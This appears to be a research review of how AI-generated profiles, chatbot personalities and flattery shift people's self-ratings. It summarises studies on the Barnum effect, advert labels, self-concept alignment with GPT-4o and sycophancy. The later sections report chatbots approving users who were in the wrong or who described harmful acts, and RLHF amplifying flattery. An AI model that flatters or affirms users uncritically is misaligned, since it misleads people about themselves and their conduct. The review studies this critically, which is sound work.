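Employees changed their self-rating in 73 reviews, about 18%. Excluding reviews where the ratings agreed or the decision was unclear, they moved towards the system's rating about a third of the time. One employee had said they didn't often make others laugh, but changed their mind after seeing examples of their jokes. Another decided they had been too harsh on themselves about how structured their messages were.

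Unlike a class in which nearly everyone approves of the same sketch, the employees rejected the system's view more often than they adopted it, and when they changed their minds they could point to something they had said. This fits Forer's conclusion that judging single statements is safer than judging a whole sketch.

Still, a revised self-rating isn't necessarily more accurate. The system overrated several desirable traits, and employees who moved their self-ratings towards the system's on those traits may have accepted flattery supported by examples. Most people who have sent hundreds of messages have sent a few well-structured ones, so a system can probably find excerpts to support many claims that aren't true of a person in general. The study did not test how easily such evidence persuades people by pairing false ratings with selected excerpts. It also did not check whether the revisions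 lasted.

### Your own profile or a stranger's

The simplest way to separate accuracy from acceptance is to have people rate a stranger's profile as well as their own. The same model writes a profile of every participant, with the same instructions and at the same length. Each participant then reads their own profile and a stranger's in random order. The researchers present both as descriptions of that participant, because labelling only one as personal could raise its rating.

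Suppose people rate their own profile 4.3 out of 5 for accuracy on average, and a stranger's 4.0. Only the 0.3-point difference reflects a real fit between the profile and the person. People would give the other 4.0 points to any profile from this system, because it says things that are true of most people, says them kindly and seems personal. The table compares this invented result with another.

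| | Own profile | Stranger's profile | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly Barnum effect | 4.3 | 4.0 | 0.3 |
| Mostly real fit | 4.3 | 2.5 | 1.8 |

An experiment without the stranger's profile would report 4.3 in both cases.

An average difference of 0.3 could also come from a minority of people. Perhaps three in ten rate their own profile a full point higher and the other seven see no difference. The system would then have described the three well and given the rest profiles that fit them no better than someone else's. Researchers could check for this by also asking people to pick their own profile out of two. About 65% would choose correctly if three in ten recognized their own and the rest guessed, compared with 50% if everyone guessed.

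Such a small difference is hard to detect in a small experiment. If the gap between a person's two ratings typically varies by about one point (a standard deviation of 1), researchers need roughly 90 participants for an 80% chance of detecting an average gap of 0.3. With 26 participants, they would probably miss it but have a good chance of detecting a gap of 1.8.

The stranger should be similar to the participant in age and occupation. If Willison had received a nurse's profile, he would have rejected it because of the details about hospital work and rated his own as more accurate, even if all its praise was empty. The researchers should also remove biographical details or ask for separate ratings of the statements about character. For Willison, a good comparison would be the praise ChatGPT writes for another Python programmer.

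Even a large difference would only show that the profile matches what people believe about themselves. Someone who wrongly thinks they are patient will give a low rating to a profile that correctly calls them impatient. To find out whether the system or the reader is right, researchers would also need ratings from people who know the reader well, or records of how the reader behaves.

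## Does being described or labelled change how people see themselves?

A description can change how people see themselves, at least for a few minutes, if they think it is based on their own behaviour and find it plausible. The clearest evidence comes from experiments with online adverts, which described people only by implication. In a more recent experiment, people's self-ratings moved closer to a chatbot's personality after a short conversation. But that chatbot hardly ever described its users, and they may simply have thought better of themselves afterwards.

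### Adverts as labels

A social label is a statement or hint from others that someone is a certain kind of person. In a classic study mentioned in The Conversation, donors were more likely to give again if someone had called them "charitable" after their first donation. An advert can also imply a label. Someone who thinks they were shown an advert for a luxury watch because of the websites they visit can guess what kind of person the advertiser takes them for.

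In *An Audience of One*, Summers, Smith and Reczek (2016) tested implied labels in four studies. The adverts weren't really targeted. People saw the same advert with different explanations of why they were seeing it, so any difference between the groups had to come from the explanation.

Ohio State University's *Targeted online ads can actually change how you view yourself* (2016) describes a first study of 188 students. After ten minutes online, they saw an advert for an invented restaurant that served "Refreshingly Sophisticated American Classics". The researchers told some students that the advert matched their browsing, told others that it matched their age and gender, and gave the rest no explanation. Students in the browsing group were more likely to think the advert implied that they had sophisticated tastes in food, and were keener to buy a voucher for the restaurant. Targeting by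 age and gender had no such effect, presumably because an advert aimed at every 20-year-old woman implies little about any one of them.

Mobile Marketing Magazine's *Can Behavioural Targeting Affect How We Think About Ourselves?* gives average scores from all four studies. The table compares people who thought an advert was based on their online behaviour with people who saw the same advert but didn't think it was targeted.

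| Advert | What the researchers measured | Thought it was based on their behaviour | Did not think it was targeted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated restaurant | Interest in buying a voucher | 4.18 | 3.56 |
| Luxury watch | How sophisticated people thought they were | 5.15 | 4.36 |
| Environmentally friendly speaker | How green people's habits were | 4.71 | 4.44 |
| Hot chocolate, shown to people with little interest in the outdoors | How outdoorsy people thought they were | 2.23 | 3.71 |

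The watch study, with 197 people, is the most direct test of a change in self-concept. It also included a group led to think about sophistication before they saw the advert. This group averaged 4.54, only slightly above the untargeted group's 4.36, so having the idea in mind explains little of the effect. People seem to have responded to the thought that someone had judged them sophisticated.

In the speaker study, people who thought the green advert was targeted at them were also more willing to donate to an environmental charity. Summers and colleagues attribute this to the change in how people saw themselves. That is plausible, but the participants may also have wanted to seem consistent to researchers who had just implied they were green.

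In the hot chocolate study, researchers asked 269 adults about their interest in outdoor pursuits, then showed them an advert with either an outdoor or an indoor theme. Keen outdoor types who thought the outdoor advert was targeted at them rated themselves the most outdoorsy, averaging 6.32 out of 7. The claim that this advert was targeted had no effect on people with no interest in the outdoors, according to Ohio State University. The table's figures for people with little interest appear to come from the indoor advert, which suited them. They rated themselves as much less outdoorsy when they thought it was targeted at them. A label can therefore lower a self-rating as well as raise it, provided that it fits.

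People can feel labelled by an advert they don't receive. In *Behind the label*, Morgan recalls that some users of the Chinese app WeChat protested when a BMW advert went to other people. They complained that the company had mined their data and then ignored them.

These studies measured self-ratings soon after people saw an advert. Psychologists distinguish the fairly stable core of a person's self-concept from the "working" self-concept, which is whatever the person has in mind about themselves at that moment. An advert for a watch could easily change the working self-concept for ten minutes but have no effect by the next day.

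### Labels based on a real history

In the advert studies, a label changed how people saw themselves only if it was plausible and they believed it was based on their behaviour. AI-generated content about the user, such as a yearly recap, often meets both conditions. If a label falsely linked to ten minutes of browsing can change how people rate themselves, one drawn from a year of real conversations could plausibly have a larger effect. This is an inference, because Summers and colleagues tested adverts, not chatbots.

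A plausible label can still be wrong. Someone might spend a month asking a chatbot about wine because they are organising their sister's wedding. If their recap calls them a wine lover, the label is based on something they did, and they may start to wonder whether they know more about wine than they thought. Similarly, The Conversation notes that people who often search on behalf of others, for presents or for a partner's hobby, may see less accurately targeted adverts. Summers and colleagues suspected that perceived accuracy matters more than actual accuracy.

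People may also come up with their own reasons why a label is plausible. *Adding Insult to Algorithm* (Petro, 2020) describes two interview studies in which people looked at the interests Google or Facebook had inferred about them. Some of the inferences were wrong or baffling, but many people looked for reasons why they might be right, or assumed that they must reflect something they had done online, even when they couldn't remember what. Neither study established whether people then saw themselves differently.

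A 2018 experiment by French, which Petro also describes, did measure this, and it used a career recommendation, which is closer to an AI-written profile than an advert is. Women handed over their Facebook data and received a recommendation supposedly based on it. The recommendation influenced how they saw themselves, most strongly among women who thought it reflected their real interests and values, and less among those who put it down to the system or to chance.

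A partial record could mislead people in the same way at work. In *Through the Looking-Glass*, Cortiñas-Lorenzo, Lindley and colleagues (2024) discuss systems that search a company's documents to work out who knows about what. They compare these systems to a distorting mirror and argue that employees may accept a skewed picture of their own contribution. For instance, an employee who mostly helps colleagues in person would leave few documents behind and might look less expert than they are. The researchers did not measure whether employees' self-concept changed.

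### When people resist a description

Self-verification theory, which the psychologist William Swann proposed in the early 1980s, predicts that people will resist descriptions that clash with their firm views of themselves. The theory is that people want others to see them as they see themselves, even when that view is unflattering, because a stable self-view helps them know what to expect and how to act.

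A rival to self-verification is self-enhancement, the idea that people accept whatever makes them look good. The two ideas often predict the same thing, such as that someone who is proud of their cooking will agree when told they cook well. Their predictions differ when a chatbot tells someone who is convinced they are bad with numbers that they have a gift for maths. Self-enhancement predicts that this person will accept the compliment, while self-verification predicts that they will explain it away.

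There is some evidence that people accept descriptions that match how they already see themselves, and some that they accept flattering ones. Petro cites research in which people with low self-esteem were more likely to stay in relationships and jobs with people who thought little of them, as Swann's theory predicts. In a 2018 experiment with critical emails, people with high self-worth dismissed the criticism whether or not others could see it. People with low self-worth were less inclined to dismiss it when it was public. But people who examined their advertising profiles were often content with a wrong inference if it described someone they would like to be.

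The advert studies fit self-verification fairly well, since people ignored the label that contradicted their interests. They also show that people can accept a label that goes slightly beyond their own view. Being labelled outdoorsy may make an occasional hiker feel more so, but it won't have that effect on someone who never spends time outdoors. How firmly people hold the view probably matters too. Most people know whether they like camping, but few have a settled opinion of how sophisticated they are, which may be why a watch advert could shift it. The employees who checked a system's ratings against excerpts from their own messages also resisted the ratings more often than they accepted them.

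Accepting criticism is the harder test, and the evidence on it is weak. Petro asked students for their Instagram data and then showed them adverts, including one for fitness classes. The fitness advert had either an encouraging caption or one that read "Put the chips down and get off the couch". For each caption, Petro told some students that an algorithm had matched the adverts to their data, and told the others that the system had failed and chosen at random. In fact, Petro had deleted the data straight away. A further group saw no adverts, bringing the total to 120 students. The table gives their average satisfaction with their own appearance, on a scale from 1 to 4.

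| | Supposedly matched to the student | Supposedly random |
|---|---|---|
| Encouraging caption | 2.37 | 2.30 |
| Insulting caption | 2.01 | 2.62 |
| No adverts | 2.35 | 2.35 |

This part of the experiment gives only weak evidence that a personal insult lowers people's view of their looks. Students who were told that the insulting advert was matched to them rated their looks significantly lower than students who were told it was random, but neither group differed significantly from students who saw no adverts. Almost half of the gap arose because the students who saw the supposedly random insult rated themselves unusually highly. The deception also failed, because students who were told the advert was matched to them found it no more personal than the others did. Self-esteem made no detectable difference to how students reacted, contrary to what self-verification theory predicts, but groups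 of about 24 are too small to rule out an effect.

### Twenty traits before and after a chat

People may also change how they see themselves without being described, just by talking to someone with a different personality. In earlier experiments by Welker and colleagues, two people's views of themselves became more alike after a conversation. In *AI-exhibited Personality Traits Can Shape Human Self-concept through Conversations*, Li, Song and colleagues (2026) tested whether this shift, which they call self-concept alignment, also happens with a chatbot.

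The 92 participants were American adults with an average age of 39. They rated, from 0 to 100, how well each of 20 traits described them. Twelve were desirable, such as cheerful, organized and loyal, and eight were undesirable, such as jealous, stingy and cranky. Each participant then talked to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024, for 5 to 15 minutes and rated the same traits again.

The researchers randomly assigned half the participants to personal topics, such as their most treasured memory, and the other half to impersonal ones, such as why cats are so popular on the internet. They did not give the chatbot a personality. They asked it 100 times to rate itself on the 20 traits and averaged its answers. Participants' average ratings of the chatbot closely matched its ratings of itself (a correlation of 0.95), so the self-ratings reflected how it came across to them.

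To measure how far a person was from the chatbot, Li and colleagues took the gap between their ratings on each trait, ignored whether it was positive or negative, and added up the 20 gaps:

distance = |person₁ − AI₁| + |person₂ − AI₂| + … + |person₂₀ − AI₂₀|

Alignment is the distance before the conversation minus the distance afterwards. Here is an invented example with only two traits.

| | Cheerful | Jealous | Distance from the AI |
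|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 90 | 10 | |
| User before | 60 | 40 | 30 + 30 = 60 |
| User after | 70 | 35 | 20 + 25 = 45 |

This user's alignment is 60 − 45 = 15. A user who moved away from the AI would get a negative score.

In the experiment, average alignment was about 25 points across the 20 traits, or a little over one point per trait. This was significantly above zero but small compared with how much people's answers varied anyway. Between the first and second ratings, answers moved up or down by an average of nearly eight points per trait.

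| Topics | Average distance before | Average distance after | Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal | 419 | 383 | 36 |
| Impersonal | 455 | 438 | 16 |

Li and colleagues conclude that alignment occurred with personal topics but not with impersonal ones. The difference between the groups was significant (p = 0.026), but the claim about impersonal topics is too strong. People who discussed cats and city planning also moved towards the chatbot, nearly half as much as those who discussed personal topics. Their shift was not significant after the standard correction for multiple comparisons (p = 0.28), but would have been barely significant without the correction.

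People who had longer conversations also tended to show more alignment (r = 0.245), with conversation length accounting for about 6% of the variation in alignment between people. The experiment can't show that talking for longer increased alignment, because participants chose how long to talk once they had met the minimum. Those who were enjoying themselves may have both talked for longer and felt better afterwards.

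Of the 46 people who discussed personal topics, 33 said their view of themselves had not changed. The average shift was less than two points per trait on a 100-point scale, so it would be surprising if they had noticed it.

The chatbot rarely described the participants. The researchers searched all 1,919 turns of conversation for the traits on their list and found explicit mentions in only 13. Direct descriptions are therefore unlikely to have caused the change, and the experiment is only indirect evidence about AI-generated content about the user. However, a search for trait words would miss most compliments, such as telling a participant who described looking after a sick parent that this must have taken real strength.

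### Closer to the AI, or happier with oneself?

The distance measure can't by itself distinguish people who become more like the chatbot from people who think better of themselves. In the invented example, the user ended up more cheerful and less jealous. Their alignment is 15 whether they picked this up from a cheerful chatbot or enjoyed talking about a happy memory.

GPT-4o rated itself lower than the average participant on all eight undesirable traits and higher on eight of the twelve desirable ones. On those 16 traits, a shift towards the AI's ratings was therefore also a shift towards a more favourable view of oneself. Participants' average ratings moved in that direction on 14 of them. The largest changes were on undesirable traits, with people rating themselves about six points less cranky, hot-tempered and stingy than before.

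The other four traits are more informative because participants' self-ratings on them started above the chatbot's. These ratings should fall if participants were aligning with the chatbot and rise if their self-regard were improving.

| Trait | AI | Participants before | Participants after | Change fits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generous | 65.4 | 70.7 | 71.1 | Better self-regard |
| Organized | 68.1 | 74.4 | 75.0 | Better self-regard |
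| Affectionate | 65.6 | 69.5 | 68.7 | Alignment |
| Loyal | 81.4 | 85.3 | 83.3 | Alignment |

Two ratings rose and two fell, and only loyalty changed by as much as two points, so these averages don't settle the question. A better test would give some participants a chatbot with a less attractive personality. If people felt less cheerful and less organised after talking to a gloomy, disorganised chatbot, better self-regard could not explain the change. Li and colleagues suggest varying the chatbot's personality in future work. Experiments with deliberately flattering chatbots instead measure whether people come to rate themselves further above average.

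The difference between the groups could also come from the questions rather than the chatbot's personality. People given the personal list answered questions about an accomplishment they were proud of, what they were most grateful for and the best gift they had ever received. Answering such questions for ten minutes might make people feel warmer and less cranky even if they wrote their answers in a diary. The impersonal list had no comparable questions.

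Li and colleagues also found that people with higher alignment enjoyed the conversation more. They propose that alignment helps people judge the chatbot's personality accurately, which makes them feel that they and the chatbot see the world the same way, and so they enjoy the conversation more. The reverse is at least as plausible, since people who have just had a pleasant chat may rate themselves as more cheerful, which would bring their self-ratings closer to a cheerful chatbot's personality.

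The study also had no group that rated themselves twice without having a conversation. Izuma and Kakinuma have pointed out that people's answers vary less when they rate themselves repeatedly, and that this can look like convergence. For example, someone's settled view of their own affection might be 66 out of 100, which is also the chatbot's score. If they answer carelessly the first time and are 10 points out, then are only 5 points out the second time, they get an alignment of 5 although their view of themselves hasn't changed.

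Welker, Wheatley and Meyer (2025), in *Reply to Izuma and Kakinuma*, accepted the point and, in their own research on human pairs, added a comparison group who had no conversation. The pairs who talked still converged significantly more than this group. This makes it more credible that people really converge with each other, but it doesn't show how much of the shift towards GPT-4o was real.

Li and colleagues argue that their impersonal group deals with the problem, because both groups rated themselves twice. This is a fair defence of the difference between the groups, since repeated ratings can't easily explain about 20 of the 36 points in the personal group. The impersonal group also showed the remaining 16 points, which could come from talking to a chatbot, answering the same questions twice, or both.

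The sample was also small, with 46 people per group. The researchers chose that size to detect medium-to-large effects, and in a sample this size, a difference with a p-value of 0.026 could turn out much smaller in a repeat. They describe the shifts as short-term and did not contact participants again. Their suggestion that such shifts could last and build up over many conversations relies mainly on research about people talking to other people.

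### Could shared chatbots make people more alike?

If millions of people talk to the same chatbot and each becomes a little more like it, they should also become more like one another. Li and colleagues warn that this could reduce the diversity of self-concepts across cultures, and they report some evidence for it. Among the 46 people who discussed personal topics, the average distance between each pair of people fell about 5%, from 532 points before the conversations to 507 afterwards.

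The statistical test makes this result look more certain than it is because it treats the 1,035 pairs formed by 46 people as independent. Each person belongs to 45 pairs, so one person with an unusual change affects 45 results. The researchers did not report the same comparison for the impersonal group, so we don't know whether those people also became more alike. If people answered more carefully the second time, their answers would move closer to each other's as well as to the chatbot's.

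Better self-regard could also narrow the differences between users. Suppose one user rates their jealousy at 50 and another at 20, and each lowers their rating by a fifth after a pleasant conversation. The ratings are now 40 and 16, so the difference has shrunk from 30 points to 24. This can happen without either user copying the chatbot, because the user with the higher rating had more room to lower it.

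The wider prediction would come true only if the shifts lasted and added up over repeated use, and if people kept meeting much the same personality. Many products, however, let users choose or adjust the personality, and Li and colleagues recommend more of this choice. They also suggest that companion chatbots could express desirable traits the user already has, which, if it worked, would support differences between people.

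Labels based on a person's own history may have the opposite effect, making people more different from one another. In the hot chocolate study, a fitting label made people with little interest in the outdoors feel even less outdoorsy, and the keenest outdoor types gave the highest ratings when the label suited them. A chatbot with a memory feature could have both effects in the same conversation, since its manner may be similar for everyone while its remarks about the user differ. None of these experiments compared the two effects.

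## Does flattery from a chatbot raise people's opinion of themselves?

Flattery from a chatbot may raise people's opinion of themselves, but the evidence is mixed. In experiments from 2025, people rated themselves further above average after a short conversation with a chatbot that supported their political views. In a three-week trial from 2026, people whose chatbot regularly affirmed them did not clearly rate themselves more highly than people whose chatbot stayed neutral. There is stronger evidence that an approving chatbot makes people more confident that they were right in a particular quarrel, but people can believe they were right without thinking better of themselves in general.

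### Agreement, approval and praise

Researchers use the word "sycophancy" for at least three things a chatbot can do.

| Behaviour | Invented example |
|---|---|
| Agreeing with a claim | A user thinks Sydney is the capital of Australia, and the chatbot confirms it |
| Approving an action | A user ignored a friend's calls for a week, and the chatbot calls this a healthy boundary |
| Praising the person | A user asks how to crop a photo, and the chatbot compliments their artistic eye |

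Agreement is the easiest kind of flattery to test, because a user's claim can be plainly false. *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* added a wrong belief to a question ("I think the answer is X") and checked whether the model's answer moved towards it.

Approval is harder to test because advice about personal matters rarely has a correct answer. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, use the term "social sycophancy" for affirming a user's actions, perspectives or self-image. They point out that a chatbot can do this while disagreeing with the user, as when it replies "You did what's right for you" to someone who writes that they think they did something wrong. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) similarly separates agreement from direct praise, and argues that they are also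 distinct behaviours inside the model.

Praise is the only form of flattery that can describe the user directly, but not all praise does. *Sycophantic Praise* (2026) distinguishes praise for the person ("you're a natural writer"), for the process ("you structured this carefully") and for the outcome ("this is a superb essay"). A user told that their essay is superb still has to infer that they are a good writer. The distinction matters because earlier research, some of it on children, links praise for the person to a sense of self-worth that depends on success.

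Du, Xie and colleagues (2025) argue in *Alignment Without Understanding* that flattery from an AI system acts mainly on the user's self-concept. People often flatter each other in front of bystanders, who can show disbelief, but a chatbot flatters in private, where nobody else can correct the impression. This argument is theoretical, and they did not run an experiment to test it.

### Why training rewards flattery

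Developers train chatbots partly on human preferences. In the usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare two answers to the same question and choose the better one. A separate model, called the reward model, learns to predict their choices. Developers then adjust the chatbot to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

*Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) cites research by Sharma and colleagues in which raters chose sycophantic answers over correct ones at significant rates. Because raters say only which answer is better, not why, a reward model trained on their choices can easily learn that agreement is part of what makes an answer good.

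Training can also turn a mild preference into a strong habit. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses an idealised version in which training multiplies the probability of each answer by exp(r/β) and then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. Here r is the answer's reward, and β controls how strongly training holds the chatbot to its original behaviour. Suppose that a chatbot starts out giving a flattering answer and a plain one equally often, and that raters choose the flattering one 60% of the time. Under a standard way of converting choices into rewards, the two rewards differ by ln(60/40), or about 0.41. If β is 0.2, the flattering answer becomes exp(0.41/0.2), or about 7.6, times as likely as the plain one. The chatbot now flatters the user 88% of the time, although the raters preferred flattery only 60% of the time. (These numbers are invented, and real training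 is less exact.)

This process works the same way whether the pleasing part of an answer is agreement, approval or praise. Feedback from ordinary users can have the same effect as feedback from paid raters. In April 2025 OpenAI released a ChatGPT update, then withdrew it because it made the chatbot too flattering. According to OpenAI, as quoted by Willison, the update included better use of user feedback.

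### Political chats and self-ratings

Most people rate themselves above the average person on desirable traits, which psychologists call the better-than-average effect. In three experiments with 3,285 participants in total, Rathje, Ye and colleagues tested whether a chatbot can strengthen this effect (*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, 2025). Hedrih describes the experiments in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"* (2026).

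| | People | Topic | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1 | 1,083 | Gun control | GPT-4o |
| Experiment 2 | 1,019 | Abortion, immigration or universal healthcare | GPT-5 |
| Experiment 3 | 1,183 | Political issues | GPT-5, Claude and Gemini |

The first two experiments had four groups of participants. One group used a chatbot instructed to validate and affirm the participant's view, another used one instructed to question it, and a third used one with no special instructions. The control group talked to a chatbot about owning dogs and cats. The third experiment dropped the group without special instructions and split the flattering and disagreeable chatbots into versions that gave facts and versions that only validated or disagreed.

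The flattering chatbots increased people's belief that they were better than average on several desirable traits, including intelligence and empathy. The abstract doesn't say how large the increase was. The effects on political attitudes were small. *What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'* (Iyer, 2025) reports that the flattering chatbot made attitudes 2.68 percentage points more extreme and made people 4.04 points more certain of them. The disagreeable chatbot made attitudes 2.28 points less extreme than in the control group and reduced certainty.

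The change in self-ratings is striking because the conversations were about political issues, not about the participants. When a seemingly neutral source supports someone's views on immigration, that person may conclude that they are well informed and think clearly. Participants did tend to see the flattering chatbots as unbiased and the disagreeable ones as highly biased, which fits this explanation. The chatbots may also have complimented people in passing, since it is hard to validate someone's opinion at length without calling it thoughtful. Or people may simply have been in a better mood, which could also explain why self-ratings improved after the friendly conversations in the experiment on self-concept alignment.

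The third experiment could help separate these explanations. Attitudes became more extreme mainly because of the facts the chatbots selected, and people enjoyed the conversation mainly because of the validation. If good mood explains the higher self-ratings, a chatbot that only validates people should raise those ratings about as much as one that also supplies facts.

People can also come to rate themselves further above average without raising their opinion of themselves. Suppose someone rates their own intelligence at 70 out of 100 and the average person's at 60. After a chatbot spends ten minutes agreeing with them about gun control, they might still give themselves 70 but lower the average person to 55, because they are now thinking about everyone who disagrees with them.

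Another limit is that these chatbots had instructions to flatter. In the first experiment, GPT-4o without special instructions did not make people's attitudes significantly more extreme. It may have had less effect on self-ratings too.

Talking with a chatbot can also make people more confident, whether or not it flatters them. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), people discussed their opinions with an objective chatbot, a standard one, or one of two sycophantic ones. Their confidence rose by an average of 0.38 points on a five-point scale, with no significant difference between the four chatbots, though they rated the objective one lower for respect and satisfaction. Without a comparison group, researchers could have mistaken this rise for an effect of flattery.

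A friendly chatbot does not necessarily raise self-esteem. In *How Consistent Friendlike Conversation with AI Companions Influences Our Attitudes and Perceptions*, 52 people both had friendly conversations with an AI system and spent a period keeping a journal. Their self-esteem was slightly lower after the conversations (2.63) than after journaling (2.72). The difference was barely significant (p = 0.045), and a second analysis gave a Bayes factor of 1.06, meaning the data were about equally likely whether or not there was a difference. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that chatbots lower self-esteem, and no evidence that friendly ones raise it more than journaling does.

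### Feeling in the right after a quarrel

Cheng and colleagues first counted how often 11 models, including GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, explicitly approved of what the user had done or wanted to do, and compared the results with those for human advisers.

| Material | Humans approved | Models approved |
|---|---|---|
| 3,027 general requests for advice | 39% | 48 points more often than humans |
| 2,000 Reddit posts whose writers were in the wrong, according to other users | 0% | 51% |
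| 6,560 statements about harmful acts, such as forging a signature | No figure given | 47% |

The main result is that the models approved of users' actions "49% more often" than humans did. This appears to mean 49 percentage points, since the three figures for the models average 48.7 and a percentage increase can't be calculated from the human figure for the Reddit posts, which is zero. That figure is zero because the researchers chose posts where the community had decided against the writer.

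They then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of these, participants imagined being the person at fault in one of four quarrels and read a reply that either approved or disapproved of their behaviour. In the third, participants recalled a real quarrel they had had and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds. Everyone then rated how far they were in the right and how willing they were to repair the relationship, both on a scale from 1 to 7. The table shows the average rating after an approving reply minus the average after a disapproving one.

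| Experiment | People | Feeling in the right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined quarrel, with a warm or machine-like reply | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined quarrel, with a reply supposedly from a person or an AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Real quarrel, live chat | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

The live chat is the best guide to ordinary life, and its effects were the smallest. This makes sense because people know much more about their own quarrels than a chatbot can tell them. Still, a change of one point out of seven is large for one conversation. Participants also wrote to the other person in the quarrel. Of those who had received disapproving replies from the chatbot, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received approving ones.

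These judgments did not differ significantly by whether the reply was warm or machine-like, or by whether participants thought a person had written it. Participants trusted the supposed AI less than the supposed person, but its approval affected them just as much. The effect was stronger among people who thought the adviser was objective.

The experiments don't show how much of the difference came from approval, because the comparison group's adviser told people they were wrong. Criticism may have made that group less sure of themselves, while approval left the other group as sure as before. Cheng and colleagues considered using a neutral reply, but found that people often took it as approval.

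These results are also mostly about one act rather than self-concept. A person can decide they were right to skip a cousin's wedding and still think they are selfish, or the reverse. The measure of willingness to repair is partly about the self. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) uses the same measures and gives their wording. Two of the repair statements are about apologising and making things better, and the third is "I should change certain aspects of myself so that this wouldn't happen again." Someone who disagrees with the third may think they have no fault to correct. But the researchers combined it with the other two, so the result doesn't show how people's views of their character changed.

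By contrast, Rathje and colleagues asked people to rate their own traits, which measures self-concept directly. Many small judgments from a chatbot might gradually change how people rate their traits. For example, someone who hears after every argument that they were right could come to believe that they are unusually reasonable. Testing this requires repeated conversations.

### Three weeks of affirmation

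*Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports such a test with 1,364 American adults. Participants in three groups had 12 conversations over three weeks with a version of GPT-4o that affirmed their views, stayed neutral or challenged them, while a fourth group had no conversations. The topics were personal dilemmas in which the user was considering something unwise, such as neglecting sleep or refusing to help someone, so uncritical support could do harm.

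The model tends to flatter by default, so the researchers made the neutral chatbot by having the model write an answer and then removing any leftover validation in a second step. This gave them the neutral comparison that the quarrel experiments lacked.

Before and after the three weeks, participants compared themselves with the average person and with particular people in their lives. The table compares the affirming chatbot with the neutral one. As before, d is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation.

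| Outcome | Difference (d) | Significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Rating oneself above the average person | 0.06 | No (p = 0.263) |
| Rating oneself above people one knows | 0.11 | No (p = 0.080) |
| Intellectual humility | 0.01 | No |
| Feeling understood by other people | −0.08 | No |
| Satisfaction with real-world social interactions | −0.20 | Yes |

Ibrahim and colleagues chose self-ratings as a main outcome in advance, so their study was a proper test of whether flattery inflates them. Based on their p-value, the true effect on how people rate themselves against the average person probably lies between about −0.05 and 0.17, so a large effect is unlikely but a small increase is possible.

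In a separate experiment with 391 participants, those who had talked to the affirming chatbot rated it much higher than the neutral one for esteem support (validating people and recognising their strengths; d = 0.73). People can evidently notice and enjoy such support without rating themselves more highly afterwards.

The affirming chatbot did change how people felt about their relationships. After three weeks, its users were nearly as inclined to ask it for personal advice as to ask their friends and family. They were also less satisfied with their social interactions than the neutral group (5.51 versus 5.70 out of 7), although they spent about as much time with other people. In another experiment, 592 people discussed a problem with a chatbot and then imagined discussing it with someone close to them. Those who had received affirmation expected to need more effort to make that person understand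 (d = 0.18).

This could also explain why people came closer to rating themselves above the people they knew than above the average person. If friends seem less understanding after three weeks with a chatbot that is always understanding, people may rate their friends lower without rating themselves higher. However, the result was not significant, so it may be due to chance.

Several things could explain the conflict with Rathje and colleagues' result. Their participants talked about politics, where agreement may suggest that someone is clever and well informed. A person who hears that it's fine to cancel on a friend may feel relieved, but has less reason to feel clever. Timing could also matter, since one flattering conversation might raise self-ratings for a few minutes, but by the twelfth, people may have grown used to the chatbot's manner. The true effect may also be small in both settings,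 with only one study detecting it.

### Why flattering advice can still help

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) found that advice from a flattering chatbot moved people away from their first inclination and made them more accurate on tasks with a correct answer. The 1,500 participants each did ten of 30 tasks, such as investing money, forecasting the stock market and sharing money with a stranger. They first said which way they were leaning, then decided either without a chat, after talking to a standard chatbot, or after talking to one instructed to be more sycophantic.

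The standard chatbot was sycophantic by several measures. It gave 63% more arguments for the user's initial leaning than against it, and it was more flattering than critical in all 30 tasks. To see whether this pushed people towards extremes, the researchers measured the gap between the average choices of people who leaned in opposite directions. Suppose people who lean towards meanness give a stranger $2 and people who lean towards generosity give $6, a gap of $4. The gap might grow to $5 if a flattering chatbot entrenches both groups, or shrink to $3 if its advice moderates them.

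The gap shrank by 0.22 standard deviations. In tasks with a correct answer, accuracy improved by 0.12 standard deviations compared with people who had no chat. Of 249 researchers surveyed before seeing the results, 82% predicted that the gap would grow. Even the more sycophantic chatbot narrowed the gap compared with no chat, though less than the standard one did.

Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that people learn from a biased adviser by allowing for the bias. If a chatbot marks every essay two points too high out of ten, a user who knows this will read an 8 as a 6 and won't be misled. If a new version adds three points and the user still subtracts two, they will read a 9 as a 7 and think too highly of the essay. On this account, flattery misleads people only when they don't know about it or when it exceeds what they are used to. This fits the finding that the advice narrowed the gap more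 among people who used AI at least weekly.

The same reasoning could explain some of the results on self-ratings. The account predicts an effect when chatbots flatter more than they normally do, as Rathje and colleagues instructed theirs to. In the three-week trial, participants had time to learn how much praise to expect. But people can only allow for flattery they recognise, and Rathje and colleagues' participants thought the flattering chatbots were unbiased.

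Beliefs about oneself also differ from these decisions because a chatbot usually has little independent information about the user's character. When it helps someone estimate a probability, it can supply a fact or a calculation that is useful even if compliments surround it. If it tells someone they are unusually kind, it is usually relying only on that person's side of the story, so flattery makes up more of the message. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) found that a chatbot's default behaviour could increase people's confidence in a wrong hypothesis when they were trying to discover a hidden rule. Judging one's own character from a chatbot's comments may be more like that puzzle than like Conlon and Schwardmann's tasks.

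Their results don't contradict the experiments on quarrels or self-ratings, because they measured choices, not traits or feelings of being in the right, and compared the chatbot with having no chat at all. Participants did become more confident that they had made the best decision, but in the tasks with correct answers they were also more accurate, so they had some reason to be confident.

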